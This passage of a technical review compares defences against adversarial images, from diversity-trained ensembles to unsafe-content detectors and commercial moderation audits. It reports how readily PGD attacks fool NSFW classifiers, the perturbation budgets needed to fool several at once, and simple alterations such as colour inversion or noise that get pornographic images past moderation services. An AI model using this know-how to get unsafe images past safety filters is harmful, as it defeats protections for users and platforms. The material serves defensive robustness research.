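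- It trains the other members to classify the altered picture as a ship.
- It does the same with pictures altered against each of the other members, and repeats the process throughout training.

If x′ⱼ is a picture altered against member j, and y is the picture's original label, member i is trained to minimize the average of

Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y), summed over all j ≠ i.

In ordinary adversarial training, a network trains on images made to fool it and has to stop relying on fragile patterns. A DVERGE member never trains on images made to fool it, so it can keep fragile patterns that the other members do not use. This helps its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

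Yang and colleagues measured how often attacks transferred between the members of three-network ensembles at a perturbation budget of 0.03. With DVERGE, only 3 to 6 percent of the images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 percent with ADP. With GAL, two of the three members were so similar that more than 80 percent of successful attacks transferred from one to the other.

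DVERGE ensembles also did better than ADP and GAL ensembles against adversarial images made on surrogate models outside the ensemble. The test was demanding because Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions of each picture and counted the picture as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE ensembles became more robust as they added members.

Yang and colleagues then attacked the whole ensemble with 50 steps of PGD from five starting points. DVERGE again did better than the other two methods, but they describe its robustness as "still quite low". They had expected this, because the training makes the members' weaknesses different but does not remove them. The low transfer rate between members did not rule out an alteration that fools all of them, since none of the attacks in the transfer test looked for one.

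### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) adds a second requirement, that the members be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one picture to a similar one. For N members, its training loss is

(1/N) Σ L(Fᵢ) + (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ T(Fᵢ, Fⱼ).

The first sum covers the members and the second covers all pairs. The penalty T encourages both dissimilar gradients and smoothness. *LOTOS* (2024), a later paper on training robust ensembles, reports that this method outperformed the earlier ones.

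A standard inequality for smooth functions shows why both properties matter. Suppose an attacker adds an alteration of length ε to fool detector A. Let L be detector B's loss on the original picture, g the gradient of that loss, and c the cosine similarity between the alteration and g. If β limits how quickly the gradient can change, B's loss on the altered picture lies between

L + εc‖g‖ − βε²/2 and L + εc‖g‖ + βε²/2.

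The middle part, εc‖g‖, depends on how similar the gradients are. The last part depends only on smoothness and the size of the alteration, and it quadruples when the alteration doubles.

With the usual loss and a threshold of 0.5, detector B misses an unsafe picture once its loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Take L = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5:

| Similarity c | Smoothness limit β | Highest possible loss | Can the attack transfer? |
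|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.6 | No |
| 0 | 8 | 1.1 | Possibly |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | Possibly |

In the second row, the alteration is at right angles to detector B's gradient but may still fool it, because the gradient can change direction as the picture is altered. GAL controls the gradients at the training pictures and at noisy copies of them, but a larger alteration can move a picture outside the area around these points. This may be one reason GAL's benefit shrank so much at 0.09.

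Smoothness without diversity does not prevent transfer either. If two smooth detectors have similar gradients, even the lower limit can exceed 0.69, and the attack is then certain to transfer.

The same inequality helps explain the gap between transferred and joint attacks. An attacker who only knows detector A follows A's gradient, so c is zero for detector B if the two gradients are orthogonal. An attacker who knows both detectors can move in the direction halfway between the gradients, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so both losses rise at 71 percent of the fastest possible rate. Orthogonal gradients can therefore stop a transferred attack completely, but a joint attack only needs a change about 1.4 times as large.

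### Four training methods in one comparison

Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, extended the gradient penalty to the inner layers of the networks. For each pair of members, their pairwise adversarially robust loss (PARL) computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of corresponding layers, adds these values over the first seven convolutional layers, and averages the result over the training images. The training loss is

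(sum of the members' losses) + 0.5 × (sum of the similarities over all pairs).

The table compares four methods of training an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks. It shows each ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacked with adversarial images made to fool an unprotected ensemble. The perturbation budget was 0.07, more than twice the usual one.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
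| Ordinary | 93.1% | 21.9% | 1.6% |
| ADP | 93.0% | 23.5% | 3.1% |
| GAL | 91.2% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 28.9% | 9.7% |
| PARL | 91.1% | 28.4% | 15.7% |

PARL did best against PGD, but random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 percent, so every method left the ensemble close to useless at this budget. The attacker achieved this without access to the ensemble's weights. When the attacker had that access, PARL did only slightly better than the other methods on CIFAR-10. Alam and colleagues call PARL's robustness to these attacks quite low and give the same reason that Yang and colleagues gave for DVERGE.

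PARL trades some ordinary accuracy for protection. Restricting fewer layers raised its accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 91.1 to 92.5 percent but made transferred attacks much more successful.

The rankings also depend on who runs the test, because each team trains the competing methods itself. In a later experiment by largely the same researchers, PGD images made against one network of a GAL-trained pair fooled both networks 75.5 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.8 percent for two networks that differed only in their random starting values. This contradicts the large benefit that Kariyappa and Qureshi found, although the later experiment used two networks instead of five.

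### What adversarial training adds

Adding adversarial training to a diversity method consistently helped against transferred adversarial images. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's experiment, the combination did better under attack than either method alone, especially at the larger perturbation budget.

The evidence on joint attacks is less favorable. At a budget of 0.02, Pang and colleagues measured 30.4 percent accuracy for ADP, 32.8 percent for adversarial training, and 36.2 percent for the two combined. They used the same 10-step attack that had made ADP alone appear much more robust than it was, so the small gain from combining the methods may not be real.

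Yang and colleagues tested DVERGE combined with adversarial training on ensembles of five networks, using a longer attack. Compared with adversarial training alone, adding DVERGE improved accuracy on unattacked pictures and on transferred images, but it reduced accuracy under joint attacks with larger budgets. They attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, since a small network that learns more robust patterns has less room for varied fragile ones, and vice versa. On this evidence, a developer mainly concerned about joint attacks would do better to use that capacity for adversarial training.

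Later methods bring the two approaches closer together. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one that trains a model on attacks against many publicly available models, which suits the likely case where an attacker downloads surrogates. Another trains on faster but weaker attacks and encourages the networks to have different internal representations.

### Dividing the picture among the members

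Another way to create differences is to give each member different information. D4, a deepfake detector by Hooda and colleagues, divides the picture's frequencies among its members so that no two use the same ones.

This design makes the members' gradients orthogonal, because changing one set of frequencies leaves the others unchanged. An alteration that exactly follows one member's gradient therefore cannot fool any other member. But by the linear estimate used earlier, an attacker who knows four equally strong members can fool them all with an alteration only twice the L2 norm needed to fool one.

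When ensemble members examine different frequencies, fooling a second member usually requires a larger L∞ budget, whereas it doesn't when they examine different parts of the picture. Each frequency extends across the whole picture, so changes to different frequencies share the same limit at each pixel. In the linear case, the required budget at most doubles.

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) combines two networks. One classifies the original picture, and the other classifies a version cut into four or nine overlapping pieces and rearranged in a fixed order. The system rejects the picture if the networks disagree. The second network cannot rely on the overall arrangement of an object, so it has to rely more on the object's parts.

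When a static attacker made PGD images against the first network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, 27.8 percent got past the nine-piece system. The system also rejected 26 to 31 percent of unaltered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 36 or 37 percent on CIFAR-100. False alarms on this scale would make an image generator frustrating to use.

Both results would probably change for a checker with only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe". Two networks have fewer ways to disagree about two classes than about ten, which should reduce false alarms. But the attack's success rate could rise. In the ten-class test, an image that fooled both networks into different wrong answers counted as detected. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so any image that fools both networks gets through. If the service also withholds images that both networks call unsafe, rejecting images on disagreement is the same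 as the any-flag rule.

An adaptive attacker can undo the shuffling by putting the second network's gradient back into the original order, then combine it with the first network's. Alam and colleagues tested such a joint attack with a single step. As they increased the budget, it became more successful than the static attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST. They note that the alterations became visible at large budgets. A single step is a weak attack, and an attack with many steps might have succeeded with smaller changes.

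### Combining different tasks

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) combines models trained for different tasks. Three object detectors (SSD512, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) draw boxes around objects and name them. A fourth model, DeepLabv3, assigns a class to every pixel (segmentation). A program turns each connected region of one class into a box, so the system can compare all four outputs. The system accepts an object if at least half of the models find it.

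In their main test of robustness, they attacked only SSD512, using 500 ordinary photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. One attack makes the detector miss objects, and the other makes it mislabel them. The first is more like an attack on an output checker, because it hides something the detector should find. The table shows mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when the detector finds the right objects and falls when it reports false ones.

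| Models | No attack | Vanishing, 8/255 | Wrong names, 8/255 | Vanishing, 32/255 | Wrong names, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 alone | 73.1 | 31.2 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 0.7 |
| Three detectors | 86.0 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 57.1 | 58.7 |
| Four detectors | 84.7 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 57.9 | 62.4 |
| Three detectors and segmentation | 86.2 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 66.7 |

Adding the segmentation model helped more than adding a fourth detector, even though the segmentation model was less accurate alone (56.5 versus 69.5). This is some of the best evidence that a model built for a different task can add useful variety. Operators may therefore benefit more from pairing an unsafe-image classifier with a model that locates body parts or weapons than from adding another classifier.

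When Wu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3 instead, the three detectors together still scored between 76 and 82. All these tests cover only an attacker who knows one of the models. The other models can then outvote the one under attack, provided that the alteration does not transfer well to them. Wu and colleagues did not test a joint attack, and their own theory predicts only limited protection from one. They derive that an ensemble's vulnerability is proportional to

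√((1 + (N − 1)c) / N)

if every pair of the N models has gradients with the same correlation c. This is the reciprocal of the factor derived earlier for the cost of a joint attack. Even four models with uncorrelated gradients would only halve the vulnerability.

### From small benchmarks to output checkers

Apart from Wu and colleagues' photographs, the pictures in these experiments were at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the classifiers sorted them into ordinary categories such as ships and dogs. The networks were also small enough for a developer to train several from scratch. Training with DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because each round requires new altered images for every member.

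An operator who combines finished detectors from different suppliers usually cannot train them together. Training new heads on a shared, unchanged CLIP encoder would take less computing, but an attack on the shared embedding could fool all the heads at once. To remove this weakness, the developer has to change the encoder, for example by adversarial training, or add a detector that does not use it.

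## Tests on detectors of unsafe images

Most models in the experiments so far classified images of everyday objects or looked for signs of AI generation or manipulation. Qu and colleagues attacked seven detectors of unsafe content, one at a time. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, also measured two combinations.

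### Single detectors under attack

Qu and colleagues published the final version of their benchmark at the computer security conference CCS in 2025. To build its set of labeled images, they first turned the 11 categories of unsafe content in OpenAI's policy for its generator DALL·E into 158 search terms. They then used these terms to search LAION-5B for real-world pictures and Lexica, an online gallery, for AI-generated ones, most of which came from Stable Diffusion.

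Three of the researchers labeled the 12,932 images. They set aside 2,786 as too unclear to judge, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the detectors' apparent errors are probably matters of opinion.

The robustness test attacked 500 images that a detector had classified correctly, and the draw was repeated three times. The attacker had white-box access and could change each pixel value by at most 0.01. A vision-language judge answers in text, so the attack pushed it toward the opposite answer until the classifier that reads its answers changed its result. The table shows robust accuracy after projected gradient descent (PGD) with up to 100 steps.

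| Detector | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NudeNet | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA as judge | 71.2% | 58.7% |
| InstructBLIP as judge | 47.2% | 56.5% |

All five conventional classifiers failed on nearly every image, although the attack could change each pixel value by only about 2.5 out of 255. NudeNet, the only one that does not use CLIP, did no better than the others.

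The averages that Qu and colleagues emphasize are much higher, at 29 to 51 percent for the conventional classifiers. Each is the mean of four tests, one of which adds random noise that almost never fooled these classifiers. That test alone contributes about 25 percentage points to each average. Without it, NudeNet's average on real-world images falls from 29.9 to 6.6 percent, and Q16's from 41.7 to 22.3 percent. Even these averages overstate robustness, because they include the single-step FGSM attack, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best.

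Qu and colleagues argue that classifiers built on a large pre-trained model such as CLIP are more robust than those trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, but this is true only against the weaker attacks. Against PGD, the CLIP-based classifiers and NudeNet all score close to zero, so the choice between them makes no practical difference against a competent attacker.

The two judges did far better under PGD, but DeepFool was more effective against them. DeepFool, which repeatedly looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, reduced LLaVA's robust accuracy to 45.8 percent on real-world images and 46.9 percent on AI-generated ones. It reduced InstructBLIP's to 16.3 and 32.4 percent. A well-tuned PGD attack should do about as well as DeepFool within the same budget, so the PGD figures probably overstate how robust the judges are.

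Qu and colleagues attacked both safe and unsafe images, so the robust accuracy of 71 percent covers both unsafe images that the attacker wants released and safe images that the attacker wants withheld. An operator who adds LLaVA to an any-flag ensemble mainly needs the figure for unsafe images, which Qu and colleagues do not report separately.

Output checkers process only AI-generated images, which were generally easier to attack than real-world ones. Every detector except InstructBLIP had a lower average robust accuracy on generated images, by up to about 10 percentage points. The classifiers were also less confident about these images, so smaller perturbations were enough to change their predictions.

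Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80 percent of their labeled images. The resulting detector, PerspectiveVision, had a robust accuracy under PGD of 92.6 percent on the remaining images and 88.6 percent on a separate set of generated ones. DeepFool lowered accuracy by at most a fraction of a point more than PGD did. These robust accuracies are the highest in the study, but they are hard to interpret. The training they describe included no adversarial images, and fine-tuning on ordinary images does not usually make a model so much more robust. The attack may work poorly on the fine-tuned model, as happened with several defenses that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

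### Unsafe images that several detectors miss

An attacker does not need to alter an image that every detector in an ensemble already misses. The detectors' errors on unaltered images therefore limit what any combination can achieve. Qu and colleagues measured these errors for each category of content.

They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the detector flags):

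F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table shows how many of the five conventional classifiers cover each category, the best F1 score among them, and the score of the commercial model GPT-4V.

| Category | Conventional classifiers that cover it | Best F1 among them | F1 of GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 4 | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 2 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Violence | 2 | 0.648 | 0.738 |
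| Political | 2 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| Hate | 2 | 0.533 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 2 | 0.475 | 0.681 |
| Deception | 1 | 0.652 | 0.673 |
| Illegal activity | 1 | 0.571 | 0.780 |
| Health | 1 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Spam | 0 | None | 0.537 |

An operator who combined all five classifiers would have real redundancy only for sexual content. For deception, illegal activity, health and self-harm, the ensemble would depend on Q16, which PGD fools almost every time. The number of classifiers in an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to how many an attacker has to fool with a particular picture.

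Qu and colleagues also scored the commonly used pair of Q16 and NudeNet under the any-flag rule, but only on unattacked images. Across the categories the two cover, the pair reached an F1 score of 0.665. If its precision and recall were equal, the pair would have missed about a third of the unsafe images, and about a third of the images it flagged would have been safe.

Adding a much stronger model does not necessarily catch the images that a weaker one misses. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe, including some with neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols. A combination that blocks an image when either model flags it would have released all 58.

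These misses overlap more than chance would suggest. Q16 missed 30.6 percent of the hateful images and GPT-4V missed 14.4 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.306 × 0.144, or about 4.4 percent. The 58 images that both missed would be 4.4 percent only if the benchmark had about 1,300 hateful images, a third of its unsafe images across all 11 categories. The actual number is probably much lower, so many of the same images seem to be difficult for both models, despite their very different designs.

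Training data had a visible effect on ordinary errors. The table shows F1 scores for sexual content.

| Detector | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |

MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, was the only one of the four detectors that did better on generated images. Many of the generated pictures that the other three missed showed nudity in an artistic style. The three shared this weakness even though NudeNet has a different architecture and encoder from the other two. An operator could address it by including a detector trained on generated images in the combination.

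Jin, Weng and colleagues ran seven detectors on the same set of generated images in *JailbreakDiffBench*, so the results are directly comparable. The set contains 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 safe images from ten generators, and people checked every label. No one had altered the images to fool a detector.

| Checker | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
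| MultiHeaded, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure Image Moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Part of the gap may come from content that a checker's policy does not cover, because the prompts behind the images ranged from nudity to disinformation. Even so, six of the seven checkers missed nearly half or more of the unsafe images. The two commercial moderation services had low false-alarm rates but also very low detection rates.

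Jin and colleagues did not publish how often the checkers missed the same images, but their figures allow an estimate. Suppose an operator combined Q16, MultiHeaded and LlavaGuard under the any-flag rule:

- If their misses were independent, all three would miss 0.590 × 0.465 × 0.551, or about 15 percent of the unsafe images. The ensemble would flag the other 85 percent, nearly as many as GPT-4o alone.
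- If their false alarms were also independent, the ensemble would withhold about 14 percent of safe images, almost five times as many as GPT-4o.
- If Q16 and LlavaGuard flagged only unsafe images that MultiHeaded also flagged, the ensemble would detect no more than MultiHeaded's 53.5 percent.

Three mediocre detectors are therefore a poor substitute for a good one, even when their errors are independent. Adding MultiHeaded to GPT-4o looks more useful. If their errors were independent, the detection rate would rise from 86.4 to about 94 percent, and the false alarm rate from 2.9 to about 7 percent.

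Speed also affects which detectors an operator can practically include in a combination. LlavaGuard took 12.6 seconds per image in this test, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MultiHeaded and 0.14 for Q16.

Jin and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-4o-mini checked the prompt before generation and MultiHeaded checked the picture afterwards. They applied five published methods of rewording forbidden prompts to 400 prompts, with several image generators. Two of the methods got about half of their prompts past both checks, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. Human reviewers confirmed a harmful picture for at most 8.25 percent of the prompts. Nobody altered the pictures, so this result does not measure resistance to adversarial images.

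Newer models still make many ordinary errors. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, generated 36,000 varied unsafe images and found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged 4.1 to 36 percent of the nude and sexual ones.

### Joining three encoders into one detector

Croce and colleagues studied detectors that compare each new image with 1,500 labeled images: 500 neutral, 500 pornographic, and 500 suggestive, with the suggestive images serving as a buffer between the other two classes. The detector assigns the new image the class of the stored image with the most similar embedding. A developer can therefore build such a detector from any encoder without training a classification head.

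They assumed an attacker with grey-box access, who knows the encoder but not the stored images. The attack altered each unsafe picture to move its embedding toward those of 16 safe images from outside the store. It took 200 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, about three times the limit that Qu and colleagues used.

One of the detectors used DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that concatenates the embeddings of three vision transformers. Two are CLIP models from different developers, and the third is DINO, which, unlike CLIP, has no text encoder. The table compares this ensemble with single encoders on pornographic images. "Adversarially trained" refers to a method described below.

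| Encoder | Flagged as unsafe, no attack | Flagged as unsafe, attacked | Placed in the buffer class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Three encoders joined | 95.6% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 84.4% | 67.1% | 6.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.2% | 75.0% | 6.4% |

The ensemble was the best detector in the table on unattacked images but nearly the worst under attack. The joint attack targeted the three encoders' joined embedding, so a single alteration had to move all their outputs together. The ensemble resisted it hardly better than one CLIP encoder.

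DINO alone did better than the ensemble that contains a version of it. A DINO model fine-tuned on human judgments of similarity, as DreamSim's encoders were, still flagged 19.6 percent of the attacked images by itself. The two CLIP models therefore seem to have lowered the ensemble's detection rate.

The way the ensemble combines its members helps explain this. Suppose each encoder's part of the embedding is scaled to length 1. For two pictures with parts a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, the cosine similarity of the joined embeddings is

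(a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ + a₃·b₃) / 3,

which is the average of the three separate similarities. Joining embeddings is then the same as averaging scores, and it has the same weakness. For example, an attacked picture might have these similarities to its nearest safe and unsafe images in the store:

| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
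| Nearest unsafe image | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

Encoder 3 still places the picture close to the unsafe image, but the joined embedding is closer to the safe image, so the detector releases the picture. Under an any-flag rule, encoder 3's result alone would have blocked it. The 5.4 percent figure therefore applies to this way of joining encoders. Three separate detectors with an any-flag rule might have done better, but Croce and colleagues did not test them.

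An operator could also withhold every image in the buffer class. The ensemble would then withhold 16.0 percent of the attacked images, ordinary CLIP 11.0 percent and the adversarially trained CLIP 81.4 percent. But each of the three detectors would also withhold about 11 percent of safe images.

### Making the encoder itself harder to attack

The adversarially trained encoders owe their results to a method called FARE. Training starts from a copy of an existing encoder. For each training picture x, an attack looks for the alteration δ that moves the copy's embedding as far as possible from the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gives the unaltered picture. The copy φ then learns to reduce this distance. In symbols, training minimizes

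max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

Croce and colleagues used ε = 4/255 and needed only two passes through the ImageNet photographs. Their method uses no labels or unsafe images. The new encoder can replace the original in systems built on it because its embeddings stay close to the old ones. A developer with several heads on one CLIP encoder could in principle protect all of them this way, but would need to retest each head.

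The same experiment allows a rough comparison between changing a detector's architecture and changing its training. The table shows the share of attacked pornographic images that each detector still flagged.

| Encoder | Ordinary version | After FARE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 4.0% | 74.4% |
| CLIP with a convolutional network | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| DINO with a vision transformer | 12.7% | 67.1% |

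Switching CLIP from a transformer to a convolutional network changed the result by less than a percentage point, while adversarial training raised it by about 70 points. The attacker knew the encoder in every case, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer, where architecture matters more. But one hardened encoder gave far more protection than three ordinary ones against an attacker who can download the operator's encoder.

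Not every kind of adversarial training worked. When Croce and colleagues trained the transformer version of CLIP with a method that relies on ImageNet's labels, it flagged only 32.2 percent of pornographic images, even without an attack. They suspect that training with these labels makes the encoder worse at handling images unlike those in ImageNet.

They also checked for the hidden gradients that had misled earlier researchers. They ran these checks on a different task, deciding which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Increasing the attack from 50 to 1,000 steps did not lower the trained encoder's robust accuracy under an L∞ budget, and an attack that uses no gradients found no additional adversarial images. On a closely related encoder, robust accuracy fell to zero when the budget was large enough, as it should. These results make hidden gradients less likely but do not rule out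 a better attack on the unsafe-image detector.

### An any-flag pair

Croce and colleagues also used the any-flag rule to combine two complete detectors. The LAION detector is built on CLIP ViT-L/14, while the comparison detector with the adversarially trained CLIP uses a convolutional encoder. The two differ in architecture, encoder training and classification method, so the pair is clearly heterogeneous.

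The LAION detector has no buffer class, so the researchers removed that class from the comparison detectors as well. This is why the trained CLIP scores higher here than in the earlier test. The table shows the share of images that each detector classified correctly, again with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | Safe, no attack | Unsafe, no attack | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
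| LAION detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Trained CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector and trained CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The figure of 91.0 percent looks like strong support for heterogeneous ensembles, but its meaning depends on how Croce and colleagues calculated it. They did not attack the pair. They attacked each detector separately, which produced two altered versions of every picture, and counted a picture as released only if both attacks had succeeded. The published totals imply the following breakdown of the unsafe pictures:

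| | Attack on trained CLIP failed | Attack on trained CLIP succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on LAION detector failed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Attack on LAION detector succeeded | 62.8% | 9.0% |

The pair failed only in the 9.0 percent of cases in the bottom right corner, where both detectors failed. Adding the LAION detector to the trained CLIP helped only in the 8.2 percent in the top right, where the trained CLIP failed and the LAION detector did not.

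Croce and colleagues describe 91.0 percent as a lower bound on the pair's robustness because a real attacker must fool both detectors with the same picture, while this calculation allows a different picture for each. The pair might therefore resist a real attack on some of the remaining 9.0 percent. For example, one alteration might fool the LAION detector and another the trained CLIP, with no single alteration fooling both.

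The bound holds only if each separate attack was as strong as possible. A better attack that fooled a detector on more pictures would move more of them to the bottom right corner. Such an attack exists for the LAION detector, which still flagged 28.2 percent of the pictures altered by the grey-box attack, computed without the small network on top of CLIP, but flagged none when Croce and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to the complete detector.

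If the attacker has white-box access to the LAION detector, the 8.2 percent in the top row of the breakdown move down to join the 9.0 percent. The pair's lower bound then falls from 91.0 to 82.8 percent, which is the trained CLIP's result alone and the minimum that the any-flag rule guarantees. White-box access is a realistic assumption because the LAION detector is public.

The trained CLIP's 82.8 percent also comes from a grey-box attack. An attacker who knew the stored images as well could target the most useful ones and might fool the detector more often. The lower bound against an attacker with full knowledge of both detectors could therefore be below 82.8 percent.

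The pair also wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of safe pictures, more than the trained CLIP (7.8 percent) or the LAION detector (1.8 percent). On a service that produces a million safe pictures a day, the pair would withhold 104,000 of them, compared with 18,000 for the LAION detector alone. The published rates are slightly inconsistent, because the two detectors together cannot wrongly flag more than the sum of their separate rates, 9.6 percent. The breakdown above is therefore approximate.

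Croce and colleagues did not compare the pair with the trained CLIP at the same false-alarm rate. The pair withheld 10.4 percent of safe pictures. If the trained CLIP were made strict enough to withhold the same share, it would also flag more of the attacked unsafe pictures, so part of the gain from 82.8 to 91.0 percent may come from being stricter overall.

Under the any-flag rule, an attack on a safe picture has to fool only one detector to get the picture withheld. The trained CLIP alone still recognized 56.4 percent of the attacked safe pictures as safe, but the pair recognized only 9.3 percent, fewer than either detector alone. This matters little for an image generator, because its users want their own pictures released, but it matters more for filtering a dataset, because a hostile contributor might want to remove other people's images.

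Croce and colleagues call the combination a proof of concept. They tested it only on pornography, and the store held less than 1 percent as many labeled images as the LAION detector's training set.

### What a joint attack might change

A limited literature search found no test of an any-flag combination of unsafe-image detectors under a joint attack. The closest tests are the attack on three joined encoders, which did not use an any-flag rule, and the 2017 attack on three any-flag detectors, which checked for tampering rather than unsafe content.

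The evidence on attackers with less knowledge has a similar gap. In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three differently built checkers, but only one at a time. Images made without knowledge of a checker's internals passed each of the three, at rates from under 20% to 100%.

Results for single detectors give an estimate of the budget needed to fool several at once. At a budget of 0.01, PGD fooled each of the five conventional classifiers on at least 99.7 percent of the images that Qu and colleagues attacked. By the linear approximation used earlier, fooling five equally strong detectors with orthogonal gradients takes about √5, or 2.2, times the budget for one. That would be about 0.022, or less than 6/255, which is below the 8/255 that Croce and colleagues allowed. Fooling only Q16 and NudeNet would take about 0.014.

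These figures are rough. The factor strictly applies to L2 distance, and an attack would need larger changes to the image if the classifiers' gradients opposed each other. But four of the five classifiers use CLIP, which probably makes their gradients more alike and reduces the changes needed. A joint attack would therefore probably fool an ensemble of ordinary classifiers with changes that most people would not notice.

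The same approximation suggests what would happen to the any-flag pair. Qu and colleagues' results put the budget for fooling the LAION detector at no more than about 2.5 steps out of 255. Take a picture for which the trained CLIP requires the full 8 steps. If the two gradients are orthogonal, fooling both detectors takes

√(2.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.4 steps,

only about 5 percent more than fooling the trained CLIP alone. Most of the 17.2 percent of pictures that fooled the trained CLIP would then fool the pair as well, and a joint attack with white-box access would leave the pair closer to 82.8 than to 91.0 percent. The LAION detector would add protection mainly against attackers who do not know that the operator uses it.

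A hardened encoder paired with a vision-language judge might be harder to defeat, since neither is as weak as the LAION detector. There is little evidence either way. Qu and colleagues did not test whether images made against CLIP-based classifiers also fool LLaVA, which also uses CLIP to process images, and Croce and colleagues did not include a judge in their combinations.

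## Audits of commercial moderation services and what providers disclose

Operators who do not want to run their own detectors can send images to a commercial moderation service. Outsiders cannot download these services' models, so they cannot directly apply the gradient attacks that defeated the open classifiers. They can still submit altered images and record the results.

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) audited OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch with about 600,000 queries. None of its attacks required a surrogate model or any knowledge of the target.

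### Seven ordinary alterations

Three of the alterations are fixed: converting the picture to grayscale, inverting its colors as in a photographic negative, and swapping its color channels. The other four, which have an adjustable strength, are two kinds of blur, random noise added to the pixel values, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

Most of these changes are easy to see, unlike the small perturbations in the earlier experiments. To limit the damage, Alecci and colleagues scored how closely each altered picture's structure matched the original's, with 1 meaning identical. For each picture and each adjustable alteration, they used the strongest version tested that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

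The researchers compared the services on 1,000 pornographic images from LSPD, a research collection published in 2022. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag, but Amazon's and Google's do not, so the researchers set a rule for each. They counted an image as flagged by Amazon if the service returned any moderation label, and as flagged by Google if the service rated at least one relevant category "likely" or "very likely". On the unaltered images, Google flagged 985, Amazon 962 and OpenAI 912.

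For each service, the table shows the share of flagged images that the service classified as safe after they were altered. The last column is calculated from these figures and does not appear in the audit.

| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI | Most images that could pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% | 26 of 1,000 |
| Swapped color channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% | 23 of 1,000 |
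| Inverted colors | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% | 77 of 1,000 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% | 327 of 1,000 |

### How many images could pass all three services

Alecci and colleagues did not report how often the three services missed the same image. Their figures do set an upper limit, because an any-flag rule cannot miss more images than its best member. For inverted colors, the calculation is:

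- Google flagged 985 of the original images, and inversion made it judge 6.29 percent of these, or 62, safe.
- Google had already missed 15 images. It might flag some of them after inversion, but in the worst case it still misses all 15.
- Google therefore misses at most 77 inverted images, and so does the combination.

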